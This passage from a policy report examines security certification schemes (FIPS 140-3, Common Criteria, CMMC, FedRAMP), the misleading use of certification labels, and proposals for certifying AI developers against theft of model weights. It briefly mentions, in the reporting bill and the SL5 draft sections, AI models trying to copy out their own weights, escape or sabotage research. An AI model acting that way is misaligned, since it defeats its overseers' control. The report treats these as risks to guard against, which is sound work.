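| FIPS 140-3 | Five years, or two for an interim certificate | The vendor submits the new version, with less work for limited changes |
| Common Criteria | Five years | A certification body approves minor changes; major ones need a new evaluation |
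| EUCC | Five years, or longer if a national authority agrees | As above, plus special rules for urgent patches |
| CMMC Levels 2 and 3 | Three years | The company judges most changes itself; major changes to its network or boundary need a new assessment |

Under Common Criteria's *assurance continuity* process, a vendor that changes a certified product writes an analysis of what it changed and how the changes affect security. If the certification body agrees that the effect is minor, it adds the new version to the existing certificate without a full evaluation. Vendors of smart-card chips have used this process often. It helps certificates keep up with the products on sale, but the certification body considers only the effect of the vendor's changes and does not test the unchanged parts against attacks invented since the evaluation. That requires a separate reassessment, which nobody has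 to request while the certificate is valid.

EUCC, the European scheme, does more about new attacks. The vendor must watch for vulnerabilities in its certified product, analyze their effect and report to the certification body, which can suspend or withdraw the certificate. A vendor can also have its patching procedure certified along with the product. If it then finds a critical vulnerability, it can release the fix immediately while the laboratory re-evaluates the product, which makes this the best of the formal answers to the patch dilemma. But the scheme depends on vendors to report their own vulnerabilities, and a vendor that fears losing its certificate has a reason to call a vulnerability minor.

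CMMC relies even more on the certified party. A company needs a new assessment after a significant change to its network architecture or the boundary of the assessment, such as a merger. For ordinary changes, CMMC relies on the senior official's yearly statement, so a lapse a week after one statement could go unreported for almost a year.

A fixed expiry date is a poor measure of how quickly a certificate becomes unreliable. NIST lists the Go Cryptographic Module, a software library, as active until November 12, 2031. A locked steel case may protect keys as well in 2031 as it does now, but nobody can reasonably expect the same of a software library over five years.

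### Continuous evidence

Providers could instead supply fresh evidence continuously. FedRAMP's newer certification path, 20x, relies more on machine-readable data and less on written descriptions and screenshots. SafeLogic's *FedRAMP CR26 Cryptography and PQC Readiness* says telemetry (automatic reports from running systems) can show which cryptographic modules a provider has deployed and where it has turned encryption on. SafeLogic sells such modules, but the claim is plausible because software can easily read a version number or a setting.

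FedRAMP has not yet tried this for Class D, its most sensitive class. *RFC-0033 20x Phase 4 Development Tracks for 20x Class D* proposed that providers first hold a Class C certification for six months without needing corrective action, meet new security indicators, and help agencies connect the evidence to their own systems. FedRAMP originally wanted pilot applications in December 2026. According to Lazarus Alliance's *FedRAMP 20x Phase 4 Is Open* (2026), it has since delayed the pilot until January 2027, and a more detailed proposal would require providers to supply parts of their certification documents through an interface that other software can read.

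Continuous checks are much better than an annual visit at finding temporary mistakes. Suppose an engineer at an AI developer opens a firewall around the servers that hold the weights and forgets to close it for two weeks. An assessor who checks the firewall on one random day a year has about a 4 percent chance of seeing it open. An automatic check every hour would find it within the hour, and customers would learn that the certificate had stopped being true, but a thief could copy the weights before the check ran.

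The developer also decides what to measure. Software can report the settings of every server on its list, but it can't report a copy of the weights on a server that someone left off the list. It also can't detect whether the engineer who approved releasing a key was taking bribes. An administrator who controls both the servers and the reporting software could send false data, so an outside party would need to receive the records directly and compare them with other evidence. Signed hardware reports make forgery harder, but TEE.fail showed it is still possible.

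Even accurate telemetry shows only whether a control is running, not whether a skilled team could get around it. To certify a RAND level, an auditor would still need people to attack the system, and to do so again as techniques improve. Continuous evidence could then show whether the tested defenses were still in place.

### Eight models in 13 months

If certifying each new AI model took 13 months, as OpenSSL's certification did, the certificate would almost always arrive too late. If Anthropic had submitted Claude 3.7 Sonnet for certification on the day it was released, February 24, 2025, the certificate would have arrived in late March 2026. Anthropic released eight newer models before then.

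| Model | Release date |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 | May 22, 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 15, 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 17, 2026 |

The comparison is harsh, because the CMVP serves hundreds of vendors and a program for frontier developers would serve only a few. But even a much faster program would have struggled. The table lists seven release dates in 13 months, about one every eight weeks, so an assessor who took three months over each model would usually finish after the next one was out. Public release dates also understate the problem, because a thief can steal weights before the developer announces the model.

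Most of the security around a model doesn't depend on which model it is. If the developer stores two models of similar size on the same servers, behind the same doors and under the same rules, an assessor who has examined the security of one has learned most of what matters about the other.

| Often changes with a new model | Often stays the same for years |
|---|---|
| Where the copies of the weights are | Buildings, locks and guards |
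| The software that runs the model | HSMs and hardware that limits outgoing data |
| Who can use or move the weights | How the company vets its staff |
| Which partners serve the model to customers | How many people must approve the release of a key |

An assessor could therefore examine the right-hand column in depth every few years and check the left-hand column before each new model goes into use. The second check could take only days if the developer kept an accurate inventory of copies and permissions. The assessor would mostly confirm that the new weights were inside the boundary examined earlier and that the software handling them had passed a security review.

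Some changes should trigger a deeper examination immediately, such as giving a new partner a copy of the weights or opening a new data center, whose guards and network nobody has tested. Routine software updates should not have to wait for an examination, and EUCC's approach would suit them. The developer would install an urgent repair at once and send it to the assessor, who could withdraw the certificate if the repair weakened the system.

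A certificate can also remain accurate but become inadequate when the developer trains a more capable model. For example, a developer with an SL3 certificate might train a model that calls for SL4 under a framework like Google DeepMind's. The developer should know that it will need SL4 before training finishes, because the weights are worth stealing as soon as the model has the capability, and hardware that limits outgoing data can take months to install.

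## How sellers use certification labels and buyers read them

A certificate records a finding that depends on many conditions, few of which reach the buyer. Suppose a laboratory finds that version 4.2 of an encryption library meets the Level 1 requirements of FIPS 140-3 on one operating system, provided the administrator configures it as the documentation describes. The vendor's data sheet shortens this to "FIPS-validated cryptography". A reseller's comparison chart shows only a tick in the FIPS row. Someone at the buying company then remembers the product as "government certified". None of these descriptions is outright false, except perhaps the last, but the buyer doesn't know which version, operating system or level the certificate covers.

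| Label | What a buyer may take it to mean | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "EAL4+" | Better than EAL4 | Which requirement the vendor added, and what the Security Target claims and assumes |
| "FIPS validated" | The whole product passed | The level, the version, the operating system, and whether the certificate is still active |
| "FIPS inside" | The same as "validated" | Whether the product uses its validated module correctly |
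| "FIPS compliant" | A laboratory agreed | Whether anyone except the vendor checked |
| "CMMC certified" | An outsider examined the company | Who did the assessment, which system it covered, and whether the status is conditional |

A buyer who looked up the meaning of the plus sign in "EAL4+" could still have missed that the Windows 2000 certificate was issued on the assumption that users would be cooperative.

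The FIPS phrases sound interchangeable but have different definitions. According to NIST, "compliant" means that a vendor believes its product meets the requirements. "Validated" means that the module has passed laboratory testing and CMVP review and has a certificate number. "FIPS 140-3 Inside" means that a product contains a validated module, possibly one from another company. NIST gives no assurance that the product uses the module correctly, so a messaging app could include a validated library and still store some messages unencrypted.

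"CMMC certified" is even vaguer. eCFR's *Acronyms and definitions* lists seven possible statuses. Four are at Level 2, and they differ by whether the contractor or an outside assessor (a C3PAO) did the assessment and whether the result is conditional or final. A contractor gets a certificate only after an outside assessment. Each status also applies to an information system, so a manufacturer could hold one for a small enclave and none for the rest of the company.

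Sellers have some room to present self-assessment as the normal case. The defense department had expected most companies with CUI to need an outside assessment, but the technology supplier Black Box says on its compliance page that the department reserves these for "a narrower category of high-priority programs". Black Box also explains there why Level 2 "Does Not Require a Formal Certification", which is true for some contractors, and it openly discusses self-attestation. The suspension in July 2026 has since brought practice closer to Black Box's description.

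### Who polices the labels

NIST owns the FIPS 140-3 logo as a certification mark, so it can legally control who uses the logo. Under NIST's *Use of FIPS 140-3 or FIPS 140-2 Logo and Phrases*, the logo must appear with the certificate number and does not imply that the government endorses the product. The number is the most useful part of the label because a buyer can look it up and compare the validated version and operating environment with what the vendor is selling. NIST also advises buyers to ask for a signed letter confirming that the validated module performs all the product's cryptographic functions.

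The rules allow the logo for historical certificates as well as active ones. A product can therefore still carry a FIPS 140-2 logo even though federal agencies are no longer permitted to put its module into new systems.

If someone reports misuse of the logo, the CMVP asks the company to stop and refers the matter to NIST's lawyers if it doesn't. When someone complains that a validated module falls short of the standard, the CMVP removes identifying details from the complaint and sends it to the laboratory that tested the module. That laboratory knows the module best, but it also has an interest in finding that it tested the module properly. The CMVP then reviews the case with the laboratory and can take the module off the active list.

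CMMC's accreditation body had less control over its name. The Cyber AB's *Who says CMMC has to be boring?* explains that the organization's first logo closely resembled the defense department's CMMC logo, which had no legal protection. The organization therefore couldn't effectively stop companies from using its mark to claim an authorization they did not have, so it adopted a new logo. AFCEA's *Defense Leadership Warns of CMMC Deceit* reported that Stacy Bostjanick, then the department's CMMC director, had warned about firms promising a certification they could not yet provide. According to PubKGroup, she said the accreditation body was considering cease-and-desist letters.

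Outsiders can't check a contractor's claim for themselves. The Department of War's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) states that the public will have no access to a list of companies that have assessed themselves or received certificates. Procurement officials can see the results, and a contractor may show its own status to business partners.

The penalties are larger when a contractor misleads the government. Baker Donelson's *Cybersecurity Compliance Remains a False Claims Act Risk* counts nine cybersecurity settlements in one fiscal year, worth more than $52 million in total. Such settlements should deter contractors from reporting false scores in a government database, but they do little to deter misleading badges that only private customers see.

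### The encrypted USB drives of 2010

In January 2010, buyers learned that a validated product could give them almost no protection. The products were USB drives that Kingston, SanDisk and Verbatim sold with AES encryption and FIPS 140-2 Level 2 certificates. SanDisk and Verbatim put the standard in their product names, the Cruzer Enterprise FIPS Edition and the Corporate Secure FIPS Edition.

According to IEEE Spectrum's *FIPS 140-2 Certified Flash Drives Have Security Flaw*, the German security firm SySS published a way around the encryption on certified flash drives on December 18, 2009. To open a drive, its owner typed a password into a program on a Windows computer. Slashdot's *Encryption Cracked On NIST-Certified Flash Drives* reports that the program always sent the drive the same string of characters after its cryptographic operations. For the SanDisk drives, Vulners' *PRION:CVE-2010-0225*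 describes this string as a fixed 256-bit key. Anyone who had found the string could open a drive by sending it, without knowing the password.

SySS said it could recover the data within seconds, whatever password the owner had chosen. The researchers did not need to break AES, because the drive's security did not depend on the password.

The manufacturers confirmed the problem in early January. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cracked USB drives show NIST certification is not so secure* reports that Kingston recalled its affected drives, while Verbatim and SanDisk offered software updates. Verbatim stressed that the problem was in the application on the computer, not the device. Kingston warned of "a skilled person with the proper tools and physical access" in a notice reproduced in iTWire's *NIST certified secure USB drives easily cracked*. Anyone who finds a lost drive has physical access, and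 people need the encryption most when a drive is lost.

NIST told *Computerworld* that, based on its initial analysis, the flaw seemed to be in the software that authorized decryption rather than in the module NIST had certified. It said it was still investigating whether the certification requirements needed to change. NIST's National Vulnerability Database has an entry for the flaw in Kingston's drives.

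NIST was probably right about the boundary, but the scope was a poor one for a consumer device because it left out the Windows program that customers were meant to use to open the drive. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *FIPS 140-2 Level 2 Certified USB Memory Stick Cracked*, blamed the common mistake of assuming that a certified product must be secure. Better-informed buyers would have helped, but few could have been expected to ask which device checked the password.

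IronKey, a competitor, responded by advertising that its own drives had passed Level 3, "a far higher standard". Level 3 requires the module to have stronger authentication and physical protection, but it does not extend the module's boundary to include a program on the customer's computer. The level alone therefore could not assure buyers that IronKey had avoided the same mistake.

### When weak sellers want the label most

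The drive makers had at least submitted their modules for testing. A label that requires little testing can attract less trustworthy sellers, a problem economists call *adverse selection*. These sellers gain a lot from the label as long as their customers don't check what it requires, while a well-known company gains little because its customers already trust it.

The economist Benjamin Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested this on websites. Let *t* mean that a site is trustworthy and *s* that it has a seal. A buyer who sees the seal should update by Bayes' rule:

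P(*t*|*s*) = P(*s*|*t*)P(*t*) / [P(*s*|*t*)P(*t*) + P(*s*|not *t*)P(not *t*)]

The result is higher than P(*t*), the buyer's estimate before seeing the seal, only if P(*s*|*t*) is greater than P(*s*|not *t*), meaning that trustworthy sites are more likely to hold the seal than untrustworthy ones. If trustworthy sites are less likely to hold it, a sensible buyer should trust a site less if it displays the seal.

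Edelman examined about half a million popular websites and two privacy seals, TRUSTe and BBBOnLine. He judged the sites using data from SiteAdvisor, whose software gave each web form a unique e-mail address and counted the junk mail that followed. The software also installed downloads on virtual computers and scanned for spyware.

| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
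| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

About 0.38 percent of untrustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.17 percent of trustworthy ones, so a site with the seal was more likely to be untrustworthy than a site without it. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he compared only sites with web forms or downloads.

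TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' reports about themselves, and those applicants paid its fees. Edelman found that it had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had not required any member to change anything as a result. BBBOnLine examined applicants more closely, and Edelman credits its seal with some positive value, but the evidence for that is thin. If the 287 sites with the seal had been untrustworthy at the same rate as sites without it, about seven would have been untrustworthy, so finding only three could be luck. His regressions found no statistically significant effect for BBBOnLine, and the estimate was negative among the more complex sites.

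TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of Edelman's study, saying that 12 percent of applicants failed and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both claims could be true without contradicting Edelman, because a site could correct its privacy policy and still send junk mail. TRUSTe also said some of the sites were on its member list by mistake. Galexia's *Trustmark Schemes Struggle to Protect Privacy* (2008) counts more than a dozen such claimed errors, many of which had stayed on the list for over a year. Even if 15 of Edelman's 50 untrustworthy sites were listed by mistake, about 3.9 percent of certified sites would be untrustworthy, still well above the rate for other sites.

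A better objection is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe measured different things. TRUSTe had no rule against sending people excessive e-mail or bundling spyware with a download. Edelman, who disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, argues that its tests covered what users care about. That seems right, and it also means that a TRUSTe seal could be accurate about a privacy policy while visitors read it as a promise that the site did business honestly, much as buyers of the USB drives misread a certificate for a module.

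These results don't transfer directly to Common Criteria, FIPS or CMMC. An accredited laboratory can refuse to pass a product, and government buyers often require the certificate, so both strong and weak sellers have to apply. The available statistics on flaws in Common Criteria-certified products don't show Edelman's pattern.

A high price alone does not prevent adverse selection. TRUSTe charged as much as $7,999 a year, and dubious sites still bought its certification. A label distinguishes sellers when weak ones must spend more to get it because they have to fix their products to pass. Otherwise, it may mostly indicate that the seller is large. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reports that the department cited an estimate of $593,800 for a small business to get an outside CMMC certification. That cost could deter a careful machine shop as easily as a careless one.

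Edelman's argument fits best where vendors alone decide what to claim. A company can call its product "FIPS compliant" without having it tested, and a defense contractor can give itself an inflated score, as MORSECORP did. If buyers accept untested claims as readily as tested ones, the companies that would fail a test have the strongest reason to make untested claims.

### Buyers who can't check for themselves

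Labels can also help buyers who can't evaluate a product themselves. A town council that buys encrypted drives can't employ a cryptographer to examine them, but if it insists on a FIPS certificate number, it at least avoids products whose encryption no laboratory has tested.

The evidence that labels influence buyers is stronger than the evidence that labels help them. Edelman cites research on comparison-shopping sites by Michael Baye and John Morgan, who found that merchants with seals could charge more without losing customers. The customers evidently valued the seals, but they may have been wrong to. BBBOnLine's label came closest to helping buyers, but it had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog of applicants. It later closed its privacy program to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined.

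Buyers are best protected against false claims when the label leads to a public record. FedRAMP lists a cloud service's status, certification date, path and class in an online register. Most buyers will never read the register, but a rival or a journalist can, and exposing a false claim protects all buyers. CMMC lacks this protection because it keeps its results from the public.

### The certificates AI developers display

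In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both publish lists of security certificates. Their lists share three labels, and OpenAI also advertises FedRAMP authorization.

| Label | What it means | Scope the companies give |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 2 | An auditor reports on whether a company's own controls worked over a period | OpenAI's latest report covers its API and business products from July 2025 to June 2026 |
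| ISO 27001 | A certification body found a working system for managing information security | OpenAI names its API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu |
| ISO 42001 | The same for managing the development and use of AI | OpenAI names its consumer and business AI products and models |
| FedRAMP 20x Moderate | The US program for government cloud services authorized the product | OpenAI names ChatGPT Enterprise and its API platform |

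The details come from OpenAI's *Security & privacy*, its *Trust Portal* and its FedRAMP announcement (2026). Anthropic lists its certificates for commercial products such as Claude for Work and its API, and refers customers elsewhere for the documents.

OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) is more informative than a row of badges because it shows which framework covers which product. Two of the eight business products, ChatGPT Business and OpenAI Presence, have ticks for only two of the three frameworks. The badges on OpenAI's security page are less clear. One reads "STAR Level One Self-Assessment" but appears beside badges for outside audits, and the accompanying text says the products have "been evaluated by" the registry that hosts the self-assessment.

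None of these public descriptions mentions the theft of model weights or names a class of attacker that the company can stop. The audits may still cover some relevant protections. OpenAI must load the weights onto production servers to run its API, so an auditor who checks who can log in to those servers is checking a protection for the weights. A state certification of Claude, TX-RAMP's *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026), likewise describes a service hosted in a production environment that a SOC 2 auditor has assessed. The descriptions do not show whether the auditors also examined research machines and training clusters, where the developer may keep the same weights or newer ones.

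Even with a wider scope, these four labels would not show which RAND security level a developer meets. A SOC 2 auditor tests the controls that a company describes, and ISO 27001 lets the company decide how to treat the risks it identifies. FedRAMP's "Moderate" refers to how much harm an agency would suffer if it lost its data, not to the strength of the attacker. A developer with all four labels could be at SL2 or SL4.

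Readers can easily mistake what a certificate covers because companies describe certificates in broad terms. Anthropic has written that external certifications, such as ISO 42001, provide "independent validation of our risk frameworks". It names its auditor, Schellman, which is accredited. But ISO 42001 concerns how a company manages AI, such as who is responsible for a risk and how often someone reviews it. A reader who knows that Anthropic's safety policy also covers weight theft could wrongly conclude that Schellman had tested Anthropic's defenses against it.

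A business customer can find out more than the public, because OpenAI lets customers with an account read its full SOC 2 report. The customer could check whether the system description includes the servers that store and train the models, and whether the auditor noted any exceptions for those servers.

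## Laws and proposals for certifying AI developers' security

Lawmakers and researchers have started to work on requirements that would show whether anyone could steal an AI model's weights, which the certificates that AI developers display were not designed to do. The US Congress borrowed most directly from an older program when it told the defense department to build on CMMC. Seven months later, the department suspended CMMC's outside assessments.

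### A defense law that builds on CMMC

The U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defense authorization act that became law on December 18, 2025, requires the secretary of defense to develop a security framework for the AI that the department acquires. The covered technology includes model weights, source code, training data, details of the methods used to develop the system, and software for testing whether it can be trusted. The law applies to any company with a contract to develop, deploy, store or host these things for the department, so it can cover a cloud provider as well as the developer.

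The framework must cover insider threats, counterfeit parts, poisoned training data, tampering, theft, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. Congress clearly expected more than one level of requirements but did not specify how many. Security must be proportional to the harm that theft or tampering would cause. The strictest requirements must give protection similar to that of national security systems, which are the government systems used for intelligence, military command and classified information. Those requirements are stricter than CMMC Level 3, which protects unclassified information.

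Congress requires the department, "to the maximum extent feasible", to draw on NIST's 800 series of publications and extend its existing frameworks, naming CMMC as one of them. The department must then amend its contract rules, or take similar action, so that contractors have to comply.

CMMC would be awkward to extend to model weights because it covers systems that handle the government's information, and a commercial model's weights normally belong to the developer. An extension would have to cover the systems that handle the weights, which would include much of a developer's research network.

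The law also covers only what the department acquires. If a developer sells the department a weaker model and keeps its most capable one for internal research, the law probably wouldn't cover the stronger model's weights, even though a thief would want them more. It might cover them if the developer had used the stronger model to build the weaker one and the department treated the stronger model as a component.

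The law gives the department plenty of room to move slowly. Congress set no deadline for the framework or the contract rules, though the framework must include its own timetable. The only deadline was for the secretary to update the congressional defense committees on progress within 180 days, by June 16, 2026, and the update did not have to be public. The department must also weigh the benefits of each requirement against how much it would slow AI development.

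### What the suspension does to the law

The department suspended CMMC's outside assessments four weeks after that update was due. Contractors must still meet the 110 requirements of SP 800-171. Section 1513 remains in force, and the department can still add requirements for model weights. If the department replaces CMMC, the law lets it build on the replacement.

The law loses its most obvious source of assurance. Congress named no assessor and did not require an outside assessment, presumably because CMMC already had both. The department could now comply with Section 1513 by writing strict requirements and letting developers assess their own compliance. MORSECORP's inflated score shows that self-assessment would be a poor basis for believing that a developer protects its weights about as well as the government protects its secrets.

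However, the department's reasons for the suspension hardly apply to a handful of frontier developers. The department still carries out some assessments itself, and sending its own assessors to those developers would comply with both Section 1513 and the suspension.

### A bill on reporting thefts

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a narrower bill on June 2, 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), S. 4656, would require companies that supply frontier models to the department to report security incidents. It follows the department's existing rule that contractors report cyber incidents. Its reporting provisions set no security levels and require no audit.

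A contractor would have 72 hours to report theft of model weights, unauthorized access to them, or credible evidence of an attempt at either. The same deadline would apply to a model trying to copy out its own weights, infiltration by a foreign adversary, and a compromised supply chain. The contractor would have seven days to report a serious vulnerability or dangerous new behavior by a model. A vulnerability that could let someone extract a model appears to fall under both deadlines, so a contractor might reasonably pick the longer one. The bill would have the department issue guidance within 90 days, which could settle which deadline applies.

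The bill is broader than Section 1513 in one respect. The duty covers incidents involving any model the contractor develops, trains or hosts, not just models the department buys, so the theft of an unreleased research model would seem to count.

The reports would go to several defense offices, including the NSA's center for AI security, and Congress would get a notice within seven days. The public would probably learn little, since the department would have to protect trade secrets and details of vulnerabilities. But the department would learn which contractors had lost weights and what level each had claimed. CMMC never had such data, and the department could use it to check whether the levels predict losses.

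### Europe, California and the White House

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. It sets no security levels. Each company that signs defines its own security goal by naming the attackers it means to stop, much as a vendor does in a Common Criteria Security Target. The company's goal must cover insiders and outside attackers not working for a state, both of which a Common Criteria vendor can leave out. Companies report to the EU's AI Office, and the code requires them to publish at most a summary.

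Two California bills dealt with the auditors. Under the 2025 text of AB 1405, people who audit AI systems would enroll with a state agency, which would create a public list of auditors but would not show that they are competent. An early version of SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers and would have given certified developers a defense in some lawsuits. That defense would have been a much stronger reason to get certified than a badge, but it would also have made lenient certifiers more attractive.

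The White House has relied on a voluntary accord. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), President Trump and the heads of six companies signed it on September 29, and it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An external auditor would add a real check at a company that has none, but a company that dismissed its auditor would not break any law. An auditor also needs a standard to audit against.

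### RAND's comparison of regimes

RAND, which wrote the scale for protecting weights, has also studied who might enforce it. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), examines how the United States makes private organizations protect dangerous or sensitive things. They count seven case studies, but their overview lists eight: the rules for chemical plants, the electric grid, nuclear power, classified contracts, defense contractors' networks, government cloud services, health records and payment cards. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity.

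They conclude that a regime needs four elements:

- an organization with the authority, money and expertise to run it
- clear security requirements
- a way to verify compliance
- a way to enforce it

In practice, one element of this list often fails. The electric grid's industry body could not compel utilities to follow its standards until Congress gave it the power to penalize them in 2005. The office that enforces the health privacy law lost 30 percent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023 while complaints rose. Independent researchers found that some of the scanners used to certify payment-card security missed known vulnerabilities, so companies with serious flaws passed. The government can no longer enforce its security rules for chemical plants because its authority to do so expired in 2023.

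The cases also suggest, fairly consistently, that self-assessment is unreliable. When the health department began auditing a sample of organizations that had assessed themselves, it found widespread failures to comply. Mitch and colleagues cite the defense department's own audits in 2019 as another example, and present CMMC's outside assessments as the remedy. The defense department has since suspended those assessments, but its audits are still evidence of the problem.

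The researchers then outline three regimes for AI developers and a fourth option with no regime. Their ratings appear below, with the closest precedent for each.

| Option | Closest precedent | Who checks | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government standards, set by law | Nuclear and chemical plants | Government inspectors and penetration testers | High | High | Heavy |
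| Authorization for federal use | FedRAMP | An accredited assessor that the developer chooses | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Payment cards | An accredited outside auditor | Medium-low | Medium-low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | None of the cases | No one, as a rule | Low | Low | Light |

These ratings are informed judgments. The researchers had too little public data to say which existing regime produces the best security, and they spoke with relatively few current employees of AI companies. They are also slightly inconsistent about the burden of industry certification, which they call moderate elsewhere.

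Under one proposal for government standards, Congress would give a new institute in the Commerce Department power over AI developers. The institute would sort developers into three tiers by the amount of computing used to train their models, with the top tier starting at 10²⁶ operations. Top-tier developers would have to meet results-based standards roughly equivalent to RAND's SL3 and SL4, and government teams, possibly from the NSA, would attack their systems to test them. Fines for the worst violations would start at $10 million, with perhaps $5 million more for each day the violation continued, up to a cap such as 2 percent of annual revenue. The institute would publish industry-wide findings each year without naming developers, but it could name one that failed to comply.

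This is the only one of the four that would require developers to be tested against a state's methods. Its weak point is that the threshold is set in training compute, which is easy to measure but only a proxy for what a model can do. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of compute.

FedRAMP would add a program with three levels for authorizing AI for federal use. The researchers match "Low" to SL1 through SL3 on RAND's scale, "Moderate" to SL4 and "High" to SL5. An authorization would last for a set period, such as two years, and major changes to a model would require a new assessment.

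The matching is ambiguous, because a "Low" authorization could mean that a developer stops only amateurs or that it also stops crime syndicates. The level would also depend on how sensitive the government's data is. If one agency used a model to sort job applications and another used the same model to analyze intelligence, the first would need only "Low" and the second "High", even though a thief would gain the same weights from either copy. That approach suits a cloud service that stores an agency's files, but the level for weights should depend on what the model can do.

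**Industry certification.** Developers would form a consortium that wrote the standards, accredited the auditors and listed certified models in a public register. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to accept the consortium's decisions. The consortium could publicly withdraw a certificate. Developers know their systems best, so they might find measures that are both cheaper and more effective. They would also face the same temptation as the vendors on a Common Criteria profile committee. The payment-card industry had a strong reason to police itself, because fraud at one merchant cost the others money. AI developers may have less reason to do so, because if a state quietly steals one developer's weights, the others may not lose anything.

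**Self-regulation.** The government would help developers without imposing standards, for example by sharing intelligence, testing their defenses and vetting their staff. These services would also be valuable under the other three options, because private companies can't do some of this work themselves, such as checking job applicants against classified records.

### The first draft of a standard for SL5

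All of these regimes would need a list of requirements, and RAND never meant its benchmarks to be one. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins such a list for the top level, SL5. Version 0.1, dated March 2026, comes from the industry group that Thiergart co-leads, whose technical side has grown to about 100 people. The group wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to implement it within six months of deciding to. It thanks security officials at Anthropic and OpenAI for their contributions but notes that this does not imply their endorsement.

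The standard is an *overlay* on NIST SP 800-53, the large catalogue of security controls that US agencies use. For each control, Thiergart and colleagues reprint NIST's text, fill in some of the blanks that NIST leaves for each organization, and explain what SL5 requires beyond that. Many organizations already use the catalogue, so their security teams can see at once what is new.

The draft covers about 40 controls from a catalogue of roughly a thousand, chosen because they take years to prepare, such as those for buildings, chips and supply chains. The most important ones concern the *weight enclave*, the draft's term for an isolated network in a single building that holds the weights and every system that needs direct access to them.

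| Requirement | What it adds to the older regimes |
|---|---|
| Hardware limits how fast data can leave the enclave | None of the three regimes requires this |
| Two people must approve critical operations on the weights | CMMC Level 3 left out this requirement |
| Only tested and signed code may run in the enclave | Covers the developer's own software, which a FIPS validation does not |
| Two encryption devices from different makers protect each link between sites | Each needs a FIPS 140-3 Level 3 module, so one maker's flaw is not enough |
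| Shielded rooms and racks block electromagnetic signals | Extends protection from a chip or module to the whole facility |

The limit on outgoing data is the best idea in the document because it does not depend on detecting the thief. At one megabit per second, copying a terabyte of weights would take about 93 days. The same connection could still carry about 20,000 words of text every second, enough for a good deal of research. According to the document, the limit works only if the weights are much larger than the data that has to leave the enclave.

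The developer sets the limit on outbound data itself, based on the size of its model and its own view of the threat. It could choose 100 megabits per second, which would let a terabyte of weights leave in 22 hours, and still report that it had implemented the control. The developer also decides which models need SL5 protection. The same kind of discretion lets Common Criteria vendors write narrow Security Targets, so an auditor would need to know how each developer had used it.

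Nobody could certify a developer at SL5 with this version because, according to the standard, SL5 needs many other controls, including most of those in existing high-security baselines. Later revisions will map the standard to Impact Level 6, the defense department's requirements for cloud services that handle secret information. They will probably also deal more directly with models that try to escape or sabotage research.

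Some of the gaps are unanswered questions. The authors do not know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough to resist a top-priority operation by a state, or whether anyone can reliably detect training data that an attacker has poisoned. They are also unsure whether long-distance links can ever be safe enough. If not, developers would have to move large amounts of data between sites on encrypted disks, which might make it impossible to train one model across several data centers.

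The SL5 draft has no section on how an outsider would verify conformity. Its building requirements come from the US government's rules for rooms where people handle the most sensitive intelligence. Under those rules, a government official must accredit a room before anyone can use it. Under the draft, the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager does this. That is a reasonable stopgap for a first draft, since no outside body has the job, but it means developers assess themselves against the document's strictest physical requirements. The draft requires tests of whether data can get out of the enclave, but it lets the developer decide how often to run them and does not specify who should run them.

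### Grading the audit separately

The SL5 draft describes strong protection but provides little assurance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) instead proposes grading audits by how much they can establish, regardless of what they find. An audit at the highest grade could conclude that a developer's security is terrible. The paper proposes that auditors cover four kinds of risk, including information security, which covers the theft of models.

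Their four AI Assurance Levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | Time and access | What the audit could miss | When it might be ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, mostly using the system from outside and reading what the company supplies | Any deliberate concealment, and gaps between documents and practice | Already in use |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with internal records and interviews across the company | Problems in whatever the auditors did not sample | Early to mid-2026 |
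| AAL-3, high | Several years, with access to all models and the right to examine anything | Tampering with the monitoring itself, or with hardware before delivery | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with several independent teams, unannounced inspections and tests that destroy sample hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates are the paper's estimates from January 2026, and those for the top two levels assumed large investments soon afterward. The paper recommends AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Its very rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for an AAL-2 audit, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels.

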